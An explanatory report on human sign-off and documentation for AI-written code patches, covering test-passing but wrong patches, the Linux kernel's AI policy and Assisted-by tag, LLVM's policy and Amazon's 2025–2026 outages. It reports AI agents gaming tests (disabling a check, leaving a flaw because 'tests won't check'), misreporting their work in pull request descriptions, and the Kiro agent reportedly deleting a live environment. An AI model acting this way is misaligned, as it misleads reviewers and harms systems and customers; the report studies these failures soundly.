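# Developer sign-off and documentation for AI-generated software patches before production

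## What sign-off and documentation are meant to do for AI-written patches

A patch is a set of changes to existing source code, usually shown as lines removed and lines added. Many software projects and companies require a named person to approve a patch before it enters their live systems, and they expect accompanying text that records where the patch came from and what it does. Both practices are older than AI, but they matter more now because coding agents write so much of the code. These agents are AI systems that edit code, run tests and submit patches with little step-by-step direction. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

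### From bug report to production

Take a small invented case. A web shop shows the average rating of each product, and a customer reports that the page crashes for any product that nobody has rated yet. The code divides the sum of the ratings by their number, and with no ratings it divides by zero. A developer passes the bug report to a coding agent, which produces this patch (a plus sign marks an added line):

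```diff
 def average_rating(ratings):
+    if len(ratings) < 2:
+        return 0
     return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The agent also writes two tests. A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One test checks that a product without ratings gets 0, and the other checks that ratings of 4 and 5 average to 4.5. Both pass, and so do all the project's older tests.

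The developer who puts a patch forward is its submitter, whether or not they wrote it. They open a pull request, which posts the patch and a description where others can comment before the project accepts it. Automated checks usually come next. *Code review in the age of AI*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, advises teams to finish tests and other automatic analysis before anyone starts reading. Then a reviewer, someone other than the submitter, examines the changed lines and either asks for corrections or records approval for the patch to go ahead. A maintainer, who has the authority to do so, merges the patch into the project's main code. Some projects also ask for a sign-off, a recorded statement by which a named person takes responsibility for the patch. The Linux kernel uses tags in the patch's text for this. The last step is production deployment, which puts the changed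 code into the live system that customers use.

In practice, these steps often happen as one. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines fixes for slow software that coding agents submitted on GitHub. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, opened an agent's 19-line fix and merged it four minutes later with no review or comment. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it, but the new code checked a stored value that it never set, so the program kept recomputing the data.

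The ratings patch is wrong too. A product with a single rating of 5 used to show 5, and now it shows 0. Neither of the agent's tests covers a product with a single rating, and in this example none of the older tests does either.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair, a field that builds software to generate bug fixes and predates language models, call a patch like this one "plausible", meaning that it compiles and passes the available tests. They reserve "correct" for a patch that makes the program behave as intended, including on inputs that nobody tested. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a plausible patch can be incorrect because any finite set of tests samples only part of what a program has to do. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) shows how crude a plausible patch can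 be, with a case where deleting one line was enough to make a project's tests pass.

In a real case, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, rejected certain points in a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary. An AI tool's patch turned off the check in that mode. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would then accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers' own fix repaired the check. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), who found the case, could not judge the AI's patch just by comparing it with the developers' fix. They first had to read the definitions of other functions. Their paper, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimates that about 11% of the plausible patches from three tools of that time were incorrect.

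Newer tools still produce wrong patches that pass the tests. For *EviACT* (2026), which presents a more recent repair agent, two researchers reviewed 100 of the agent's test-passing patches by hand. They judged 78 correct and 12 fitted only to the tests, and could not decide on the other 10. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used strengthened tests to expose wrong patches that had passed the original ones, and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes, which, like the ratings patch, handle the main case but miss edge cases.

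Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which novice programmers also wrote patches that did little more than pass the tests. A patch can be correct without matching the human fix. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' fixes.

### What low explainability means here

A reviewer can read every line of the ratings patch, run it, and step through it with any input. People call AI-written code hard to explain because they lack a reliable account of why the model wrote, in this case, "fewer than 2" instead of "fewer than 1". That reason matters for judging the patch. If a colleague had written it, the reviewer would ask, and might learn that it was a slip, or that the shop hides averages based on one customer's opinion, in which case the patch might be correct.

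A reviewer can ask a model the same question and will get a fluent answer, but that answer is just another model output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model generates its self-explanation through the same process as its original response, without access to information about how it produced that response. However, in the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict what the explaining models would do next. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information on average, but a reviewer with one patch and one explanation still can't tell whether that explanation matches how the model produced the patch.

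The reasoning text that some models write while they work is a richer source, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked it against the code. They took 400 runs by four models and extracted about 191 checkable claims per run, such as what an existing function returns. At least 9.6% of the claims were false. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the runs that solved their task, so the presence of one is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Yet the researchers traced two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches to specific false claims, and when they corrected such a claim, the agent repaired the linked defect 89% of the time. In one run that passed its tests, the model left a known side effect in place because "tests won't check". The reasoning text therefore often contains the claim that explains a defect, but someone has to pick it out, and only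 about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was behind a defect. Commercial models typically do not expose this text.

That leaves the submitter as the person to question, and the submitter may not be able to explain the change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of those who answered, 24% said that at least half the time they met a submitter who could not explain or justify a change. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 49% said this happened more often and 26% said it happened less often. One interviewee recalled the reply "AI just did this and I left it like that."

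### Four kinds of patch documentation

Patch documentation is the text that accompanies a patch. It covers four different things, and projects that ask for "documentation" do not always say which they want.

| Kind | Entry for the ratings patch | Problem it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Code by a coding agent (model and version), submitted by a named developer | Finding related patches later; knowing whom to ask |
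| Effect | Returns 0 for products without ratings | Spotting a mismatch between intended and actual behaviour |
| Reason | The page crashes when it divides by zero | Judging whether the patch solves the right problem |
| Test evidence | Two new tests and all older tests pass | Repeating the checks; seeing which cases nobody tried |

The simplest record of origin is a provenance label, a note saying whether a person or an AI system produced the code. If the shop learns that one version of a model habitually gets boundary conditions wrong, labels let it find that model's other patches without searching everything. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, list unmarked generated code among the things that make software harder to track and maintain. Some of the reviewers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed wanted the information because they did not know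 how closely to read a patch when they could not tell how much of it the submitter had worked on. But a label does not help anyone decide whether a product with one rating should show 0.

A reviewer can compare a statement of effect with the code line by line. In the ratings case, the entry is true but incomplete, because the patch also returns 0 for products with one rating. Agents sometimes write less accurate descriptions than this. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with patches in 23,247 pull requests from agents and flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches. They also sorted 432 partial and full mismatches by hand. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had never made. The 1.7% is a rough figure, because their automatic measure missed nearly half of the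 mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. The measure is based on the description's length, its wording and the types of file it mentions, so it could not detect the omission in the ratings entry.

Low explainability does the most damage to the record of reasons, though not to all of it. The submitter can still state and vouch for why the shop wants the change, with a link to the bug report, but nobody can vouch for why the model chose one condition over another. A project that asks submitters for reasons therefore gets more from the shop's explanation of why it wants the change than from the model's generated explanation of its own choices.

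Test evidence looks like the firmest of the four because anyone can rerun the tests, but the agent often wrote them. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test may share the misreading of the bug report that produced the bad patch. They want evaluators to record which tests the tool could see while it worked and which they held back. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests tell good patches from bad. The best configuration's tests reproduced the reported bug on 59% of 619 tasks, but they also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9%. A statement that all tests pass is more useful when the documentation lists the inputs and names who chose them.

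### Three purposes of human approval

The obvious purpose of approval is to find defects. A reviewer who asks what happens with exactly one rating has caught what the tests missed, and this is the only one of the three purposes that deals directly with plausible but wrong patches. Finding such defects is also demanding. Gao and colleagues report a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who listed omitted edge cases and unconfirmed assumptions among the faults in AI-written code that are hard to diagnose. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code becomes a formality because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. That argument depends on how many defects human reviewers catch, which is an empirical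 question.

Approval also assigns responsibility. GitHub says the developer who merges code is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Respondents quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) tied human oversight to legal exposure, and the paper notes that tools cannot bear responsibility. Amazon reportedly demanded senior approval after a series of outages, which at least establishes who is responsible for a patch. Sign-off does not itself fix defects, but a named approver gives the company someone to call when the ratings page malfunctions, and expecting that call gives the approver some reason to review more carefully.

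The remaining purpose is to ensure that someone understands the code. Whoever has to repair the ratings page at night needs to know where the averages come from, and if an agent wrote the patch, the reviewer may be the only person who has ever read it. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' online discussions, reviewers form a mental picture of a change by reviewing it attentively, and shallow or automated review weakens that picture. In a survey sponsored by an AI review vendor, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues were split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and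 38% disagreeing.

An approval can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. If the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading the patch, the approval still records who is responsible, but any defect goes through and nobody learns anything from the review.

### Detection rate and false rejection

Two rates describe how well reviewers sort patches. The detection rate is the share of defective patches that reviewers identify as defective. Some studies count individual defects instead, which gives a lower figure when a reviewer notices only one of three defects in a patch. The false rejection rate is the share of correct patches that reviewers reject. The two rates need to be considered together because a reviewer who rejects every patch lets no defects through.

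Public records mostly contain something else, the share of patches accepted. Write $p$ for the share of submitted patches that are defective, $d$ for the share of those that reviewers reject, and $f$ for the false rejection rate. The share accepted is then

$$a = 1 - [\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,].$$

Suppose 20 of 100 patches are defective. A team that rejects those 20 has the same 80% acceptance share as a team that rejects 20 at random, but the second team stops on average only 4 defective patches and rejects 16 good ones. The acceptance share also rises when agents improve and $p$ falls, even if the reviewers do nothing differently. And $d$ overstates how well reviewers detect defects, because a maintainer may reject a defective patch for its style, or because the project doesn't want the feature, without having seen the defect. To separate these quantities, someone has to determine, independently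 of the reviewers' decisions, which patches are defective.

Qi and colleagues did a little of this for performance fixes. Maintainers had merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes they had decided on, and they gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover, which is not always an error, but a reviewer would want to know about it. The researchers also managed to run 23 rejected fixes, of which six delivered the claimed speed-up. The samples are small, the researchers chose the merged fixes partly for ease of testing, and a rejected fix may be fast and still unwelcome, so the counts can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false rejection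 rate. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as the agent's record of earlier merges in the repository grew, but it was no higher for fixes that came with tests.

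## The Linux kernel's rule that a person must sign for AI-written code

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Developers email patches to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the kernel review them and merge the ones they accept. The merged patches then go to Linus Torvalds, who started the project and still leads it. Torvalds merged a short document on AI coding assistants, *coding-assistants.rst*, on 10 February 2026, according to the source code's history log. Under it, a person had to sign for every AI-written patch, and the patch should carry a label showing that AI had helped. By November the maintainers had stopped asking for the label but still required the signature.

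### The submitter's duties

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* requires all code to be compatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change the kernel but obliges those who distribute it to share their source code. Its central clause states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags," which are lines at the end of a patch's message with a person's name and email address. The document bans this because only humans can legally certify the statement behind the tag.

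The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The wording of these clauses stayed the same through the 2026 revisions. They don't define "review" or require the submitter to record how they did it, so the Signed-off-by line doesn't show how thorough the review was.

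### What the signature certifies

By adding the tag, a developer agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the kernel project adopted in 2004 after the software company SCO had sued IBM over code in Linux. The developer certifies that they wrote the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits them to submit it; or that they received it from someone who certified the same and are passing it on unchanged. They also agree that the record of the contribution is public, but they do not certify that the code works.

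AI makes even this limited promise harder to give. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* (2026) cites an analysis by the software company Red Hat, which warned that models learn from code under many licences, so a developer can't be sure where a model's output comes from. The kernel's document doesn't resolve that uncertainty, and it makes the signer bear the risk.

Two other tags deal with quality. A reviewer who adds Reviewed-by states that they did a technical review of the patch, that the submitter dealt with their concerns, and that they know of no problem serious enough to keep it out. The kernel's definition expressly excludes any guarantee that the code will work. Tested-by means that the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment.

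An invented example shows the tags together. A driver for a temperature sensor averages its stored readings and divides by zero if a user asks for the average before the first reading arrives. The label follows the format the kernel used in summer 2026.

```text
hwmon: roomtemp: avoid division by zero without readings

The driver divides the sum of its readings by their number, which is zero before the first reading arrives. It should return 0 in that case.

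Fixes: 3f1c9a7b2d40 ("hwmon: roomtemp: report average")
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ben Okafor <ben@example.org>
Tested-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Chen Li <chen@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Dana Weiss <dana@example.org>
```

| Tag | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|
| Fixes | Which earlier patch introduced the bug |
| Assisted-by | A large language model (LLM) helped |
| Signed-off-by (Ben) | The submitter certifies the right to contribute the code |
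| Tested-by | Ana ran the patch and it worked for her |
| Reviewed-by | Chen examined the patch and knows of no serious problem |
| Signed-off-by (Dana) | The maintainer who merged the patch certifies its origin in turn |

Suppose the model again wrote "fewer than 2" instead of "fewer than 1", so that a sensor with a single reading of 21 degrees reports 0. Every tag on this incorrect patch would still be truthful, because Ben has the right to submit the code, Ana saw the crash disappear, and Chen read the patch without noticing the problem.

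### How the rule came about

In July 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer at Nvidia, proposed shared configuration files for AI assistants and guidelines for their use (Brown, 2026, *Kernel News*). Levin had also submitted the patch that did most to strengthen the argument for labelling AI-generated code. An LLM had written the whole patch, including its message, and Levin submitted it to Linux 6.15 without disclosing this. According to Tom's Hardware, the patch worked but slowed the kernel down, although other developers had reviewed and tested it. Torvalds conceded that the review had been inadequate, partly because nothing marked the code as AI-generated.

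The kernel's senior maintainers discussed AI-written code in Tokyo at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 invited developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this agreement but did not commit to enforcing it. His December 2025 patch, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, included a notice telling AI assistants to read the rules before contributing.

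Some maintainers wanted the guidance to go further, and in January 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes pushed for language aimed at "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made submissions. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Torvalds answered that documentation would never fix the problem because people who send slop don't label it. He wanted the guidance to treat AI as just another tool.

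Torvalds defended the same view in October, when he sarcastically told another developer to give up compilers and write in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce. He meant that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever they used to make it. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler uses fixed rules to translate decisions the programmer has already made, while a coding model's output includes new decisions, such as the "2" in the sensor patch, that the submitter has to notice before they can understand them. But Torvalds's demand for understanding doesn't depend on the comparison, and an Assisted-by tag doesn't show that a submitter has met it.

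### The short life of the Assisted-by tag

News reports disagreed on whether the tag was compulsory. Tom's Hardware called it a requirement, while It's FOSS wrote that patches "should" carry it. The kernel's document on AI assistants also used "should", but its general guide to submitting patches stated that contributors "need to" add the tag and that failure to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work". Pinchart (2026) quotes that passage in a reply to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. In practice, contributors were firmly expected to add the tag, but there was no procedure for enforcing this.

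It also changed quickly, as three versions of the document show.

| Version | Label | Procedure for finding and fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | Assisted-by, with the tool's name and model version | None |
| August 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` | Added |
| November 2026 | None | Kept, without the instruction to add a label |

The original format, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`, had two purposes, which Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the kernel mailing list in July (Corbet, 2026). The project could find patches made with a particular model's help if a court ruled that the model's output infringed copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet could not guess whether the format would ever prove useful for either purpose.

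Christian Brauner, another maintainer, thought the tags mostly gave AI companies free advertising in the kernel's permanent history. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) said he would rather abolish disclosure, but offered `Assisted-by: LLM` as a compromise so that reviewers would still know to take extra care. Experiments on whether such labels make reviewers more careful have given mixed results. The project adopted the shorter tag, which meant giving up both of the original purposes, since nobody can find one model's patches by searching for "LLM".

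Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, opposed a proposal to remove the tag. He wrote that it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). He added that if he suspected someone was hiding AI use, he could ask, "and if they lie, well, that's on them."

Maintainers can't establish who is lying about AI use. In a July 2026 exchange on the mailing list, one developer pointed out that a submitter can always deny having used AI, and that even a patch with many telltale signs offers no definite proof. He believed that this had already happened among memory management developers. A rule that maintainers can't enforce penalises honest submitters. Another developer replied that hiding AI use also has consequences, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more of someone they think deceived them. That deters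 regular contributors, who have a reputation to protect, much more than a stranger who sends one patch and never returns.

Even honest contributors could be unsure when to use the tag. One participant in the July debate asked how much help should call for it, and contrasted a patch that a model wrote from a single request with one whose lines the submitter had carefully checked. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the tasks, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. In the same thread, Hellwig (2026) argued that attribution was worth having for older tools that change code by fixed rules, where the message includes the script the contributor ran. A reviewer can rerun such a script and get the same patch, but can't reproduce a patch from a model's name.

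When Corbet circulated the shorter tag in July, he noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels from patches before merging them, which went against the policy.

### Counting the labels

Corbet found the tag on 706 patches in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test release, the count was 1,884 of 18,533, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans, which cites the Linux news site LWN. The counts don't show whether the increase came from more people following the rule or more people using AI. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Some of those contributors may use a model for only a few of their patches.

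A short calculation shows what such numbers do to the label's value. Write $s$ for the share of patches made with AI help and $t$ for the share with a label, and assume that nobody adds the label falsely. The chance that an unlabelled patch had AI help is then

$$\frac{s - t}{1 - t}.$$

If AI helped with half of all patches and 10% of all patches carry the label, then AI helped with 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, of the unlabeled ones. A reviewer who relaxed whenever the label was missing would be wrong to do so almost half the time.

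Corbet thought ignorance of the rule was one of the biggest reasons so few people complied. Others knew the rule but kept quiet about using AI, partly because they feared a backlash, and Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag would scare people away from the tools. At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, Corbet told attendees to enforce the rule or drop it, and they chose to drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find one useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

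Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove the tag the next day. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart objected that the project should make its expectations clear even if some people ignored them. Torvalds made his remark about compilers in response to this objection.

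The maintainers still request disclosure in a separate kernel document on generated content, and summit attendees suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers see that email, but it does not become part of the message stored with the code. The label therefore remains useful during review but loses most of its usefulness for finding related patches years later.

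LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects to this. It argues that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code was the cause. That is a real loss, though so many patches were unlabelled that the old tags would not have shown this reliably either. LPAR also concludes that without labels nobody could enforce the GPL in the United States, because the US Copyright Office requires applicants to say which parts of a work AI generated. The post acknowledges that the courts have not settled the matter, and the tag would have been weak evidence anyway, because it marked whole patches without showing which lines a person had written.

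### A procedure for machine-made bug fixes

While the label shrank and disappeared, the Linux kernel document gained instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. They require an assistant to read the full process documentation first, not just passages found by keyword search. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program or sequence of steps that triggers the bug. If the bug isn't real, the assistant must stop.

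Otherwise the assistant has to write a fix, build the kernel, and confirm that the fix works, either with the reproducer or by repeating its whole analysis. If the fix fails, the assistant must discard it and try another. The fix must pass the kernel's automatic style checker and add no compiler warnings. The commit message has to describe the problem and the solution and include a Fixes tag. The assistant must also state anything it could not do, such as testing the fix. It may not add a Signed-off-by or send anything itself, and a person decides what to do with the result.

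The stated reason for disclosing failures is that maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. Maintainers can check the test evidence these instructions call for, unlike the code's origin given in the Assisted-by tag. But a reproducer has the same weakness as agents' other tests. The faulty sensor patch would pass it, and the reviewer would still have to think of the case of a sensor with one reading.

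The kernel project also uses AI to review patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and an arrangement, announced in August, to run several leading models on each patch. These reviews don't depend on contributors admitting that they used AI.

### LLVM and the cost of review

LLVM, a widely used collection of compilers and tools for building them, expects more of the submitter. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before they ask another person to look. They count as the author and are fully accountable. They should also be able to answer questions about the work during review. The kernel's document has no equivalent clause, and it matters because a reviewer can test it. If the reviewer asks what happens with one reading,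 the answer will show something about whether the submitter understands the patch. (How well people understand code that an AI wrote for them is a separate matter.)

LLVM's policy strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, covering the motivation, approach, expected impact and any open questions. Contributors should also label substantial amounts of generated content, for example with an Assisted-by line. The stated purpose of labeling is to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM came from AI, so the policy never relied on the uses that the kernel's detailed tag failed to serve.

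LLVM's main argument is about reviewers' workload. Maintainers used to review almost anything a stranger posted, because the effort of writing a patch suggested that the person might become a long-term contributor. A coding agent removes most of that effort but leaves reviewers with as much work as before. LLVM calls a patch "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the patch is worth to the project. By this standard, a correct patch can still be unwelcome. For example, a project loses by accepting a 3,000-line change that takes a maintainer two days to check and makes a rarely used feature slightly faster.

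The remedy is therefore to make the patch smaller, simpler or more useful. Evidence that saves the reviewer work also counts. The policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks mathematically whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning.

This approach avoids the detection problem that defeated the kernel's tag, because LLVM maintainers don't have to prove that an AI wrote a patch. A maintainer who suspects a violation pastes a standard reply asking the submitter to justify why the patch deserves a review. If the patch doesn't improve, the maintainer can mark it "extractive" and ask moderators to lock the conversation. But the approach relies on maintainers' discretion. According to the policy, nobody can weigh these factors objectively, so a newcomer's honest but clumsy patch may get the same treatment as slop.

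LLVM also tries to protect newcomers by forbidding the use of AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which exist so that beginners can learn from them, and by encouraging maintainers to spend time on new people. Torvalds, by contrast, said at the Prague summit that the time had come to make it harder for new people to contribute code to the kernel, according to the LWN report that LPAR quotes. The two projects differ on automation too. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including review tools that publish comments no person has checked.

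Other projects have different rules. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, an operating system related to Unix, treats LLM output as "tainted" code that needs written approval from its core developers. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids Assisted-by lines, according to an LWN report quoted in the kernel's July debate.

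### Whether such policies change anything

There is little evidence on the effects of such rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked the adoption of AI policies to more disclosure of AI use and more extensive discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, because projects that receive many AI-written patches have the most reason to adopt a policy and would see more disclosures and longer discussions anyway.

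Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries to compare how they review pull requests by people and by AI. For AI pull requests, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review, compared with 14.6% for human ones. The share who would block approval while some uncertainty remained was 43.9% for AI pull requests and 19.4% for human ones. These answers are self-reported, and actual reviews may be less strict. They suggest that reviewers want a person to answer for the code, which the kernel's signature provides. But Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims made for a change, and a signer who has only skimmed the code can't do that.

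None of these figures measures defects. A researcher could in principle count them from the kernel's records, because a Fixes tag names the patch that introduced a bug. For the months when the Assisted-by tag was in use, the researcher could check whether patches with the tag later needed more fixes than patches without it. Missing tags would make this comparison much less reliable. If close to half of the untagged patches also had AI help, the comparison would understate any difference between human and AI-assisted code. The contributors who added the tag may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

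## Amazon's reported senior approval rule after its outages

In March 2026, after a series of outages at Amazon, the press reported that the company had adopted a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted patches. Amazon says it never introduced such a rule. The reported rule is stricter than the Linux kernel's, under which developers sign off on their own AI-assisted patches. Enough is public about three of the outages to judge whether the reported rule would have helped.

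### The December interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing arm. In mid-December 2025, its Cost Explorer tool, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in parts of mainland China for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup in which the tool ran.

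Amazon answered in February that the cause was user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role, which is a named set of permissions, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that no customer had asked about the interruption. Amazon did not address the reported deletion in its statement, but the two accounts are compatible, because the misconfigured role could have allowed Kiro to delete the environment when it chose to.

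An earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". After the incident, the company made peer review mandatory for production access.

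The newspaper also linked a second AWS incident to AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected any customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### The March outages and the briefing note

Amazon's retail site had two large failures in the first week of March. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. The Times of India's *Amazon orders 90-day reset, here’s what the new policy means for engineers*, which relays a Business Insider article based on internal documents, says this failure caused nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. The documents reportedly identified Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the main contributors.

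On 5 March Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Orders in North America fell by 99%, and the company lost an estimated 6.3 million orders in a day. Amazon publicly blamed a "software code deployment". According to the internal documents, someone had put a change into production without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process.

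Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the store's technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" over several months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that the note also included the senior sign-off rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone at Amazon deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, citing the Financial Times' comparison of two versions of the document.

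### What Amazon disputes

In a correction published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

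This disagreement is partly about definitions. Amazon's correction covered outages within a single week, while the briefing note covered several months. An incident can also count as "Gen-AI assisted" in the note without involving AI-written code, because an engineer may write a change themselves while following an AI tool's advice. But it is hard to see how the cause was "unrelated to AI" when the bad advice came from an AI tool. The old wiki page and the weak safeguards were also causes.

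An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (*'Proceed with caution'*, 2026). It is unclear from published accounts whether Treadwell proposed the rule and then dropped it, or whether the note meant something narrower than reporters understood. Later commentary, including the Wharton School's analysis *Governing AI Agents*, has often repeated the rule as fact.

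### The 90-day reset

The reports agree more closely on a set of temporary rules. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most important parts of the store. Treadwell attributed some of the failures to missing or bypassed basic safeguards, such as a requirement that two people authorise each code change.

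The rules applied for 90 days to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record every production change in an internal approval tool called Modeled Change Management, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability standards. Directors and vice-presidents had to audit the code changes in their organisations. Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

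These rules don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. According to The Times of India, an Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the policy didn't require sign-off specifically from senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. The spokesperson disputed who has to approve a change but didn't dispute that the reset took place. So Amazon seems to have asked for more reviewers and better records on its critical systems, without requiring the reviewers to be senior.

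### Senior approval tested against the three incidents

Suppose the reported rule had been in force since the autumn of 2025. It would have fitted the three incidents poorly.

| Incident | Would the rule have applied? | Safeguard closer to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| December, Cost Explorer | No, because the reported deletion was an action, not a patch | Narrower permissions for the agent |
| 2 March, delivery times | Perhaps, if the engineer had declared the AI's help | Up-to-date internal documentation; staged deployment |
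| 5 March, checkout | Probably not, because AI apparently played no part | A system that blocks unapproved changes; staged deployment |

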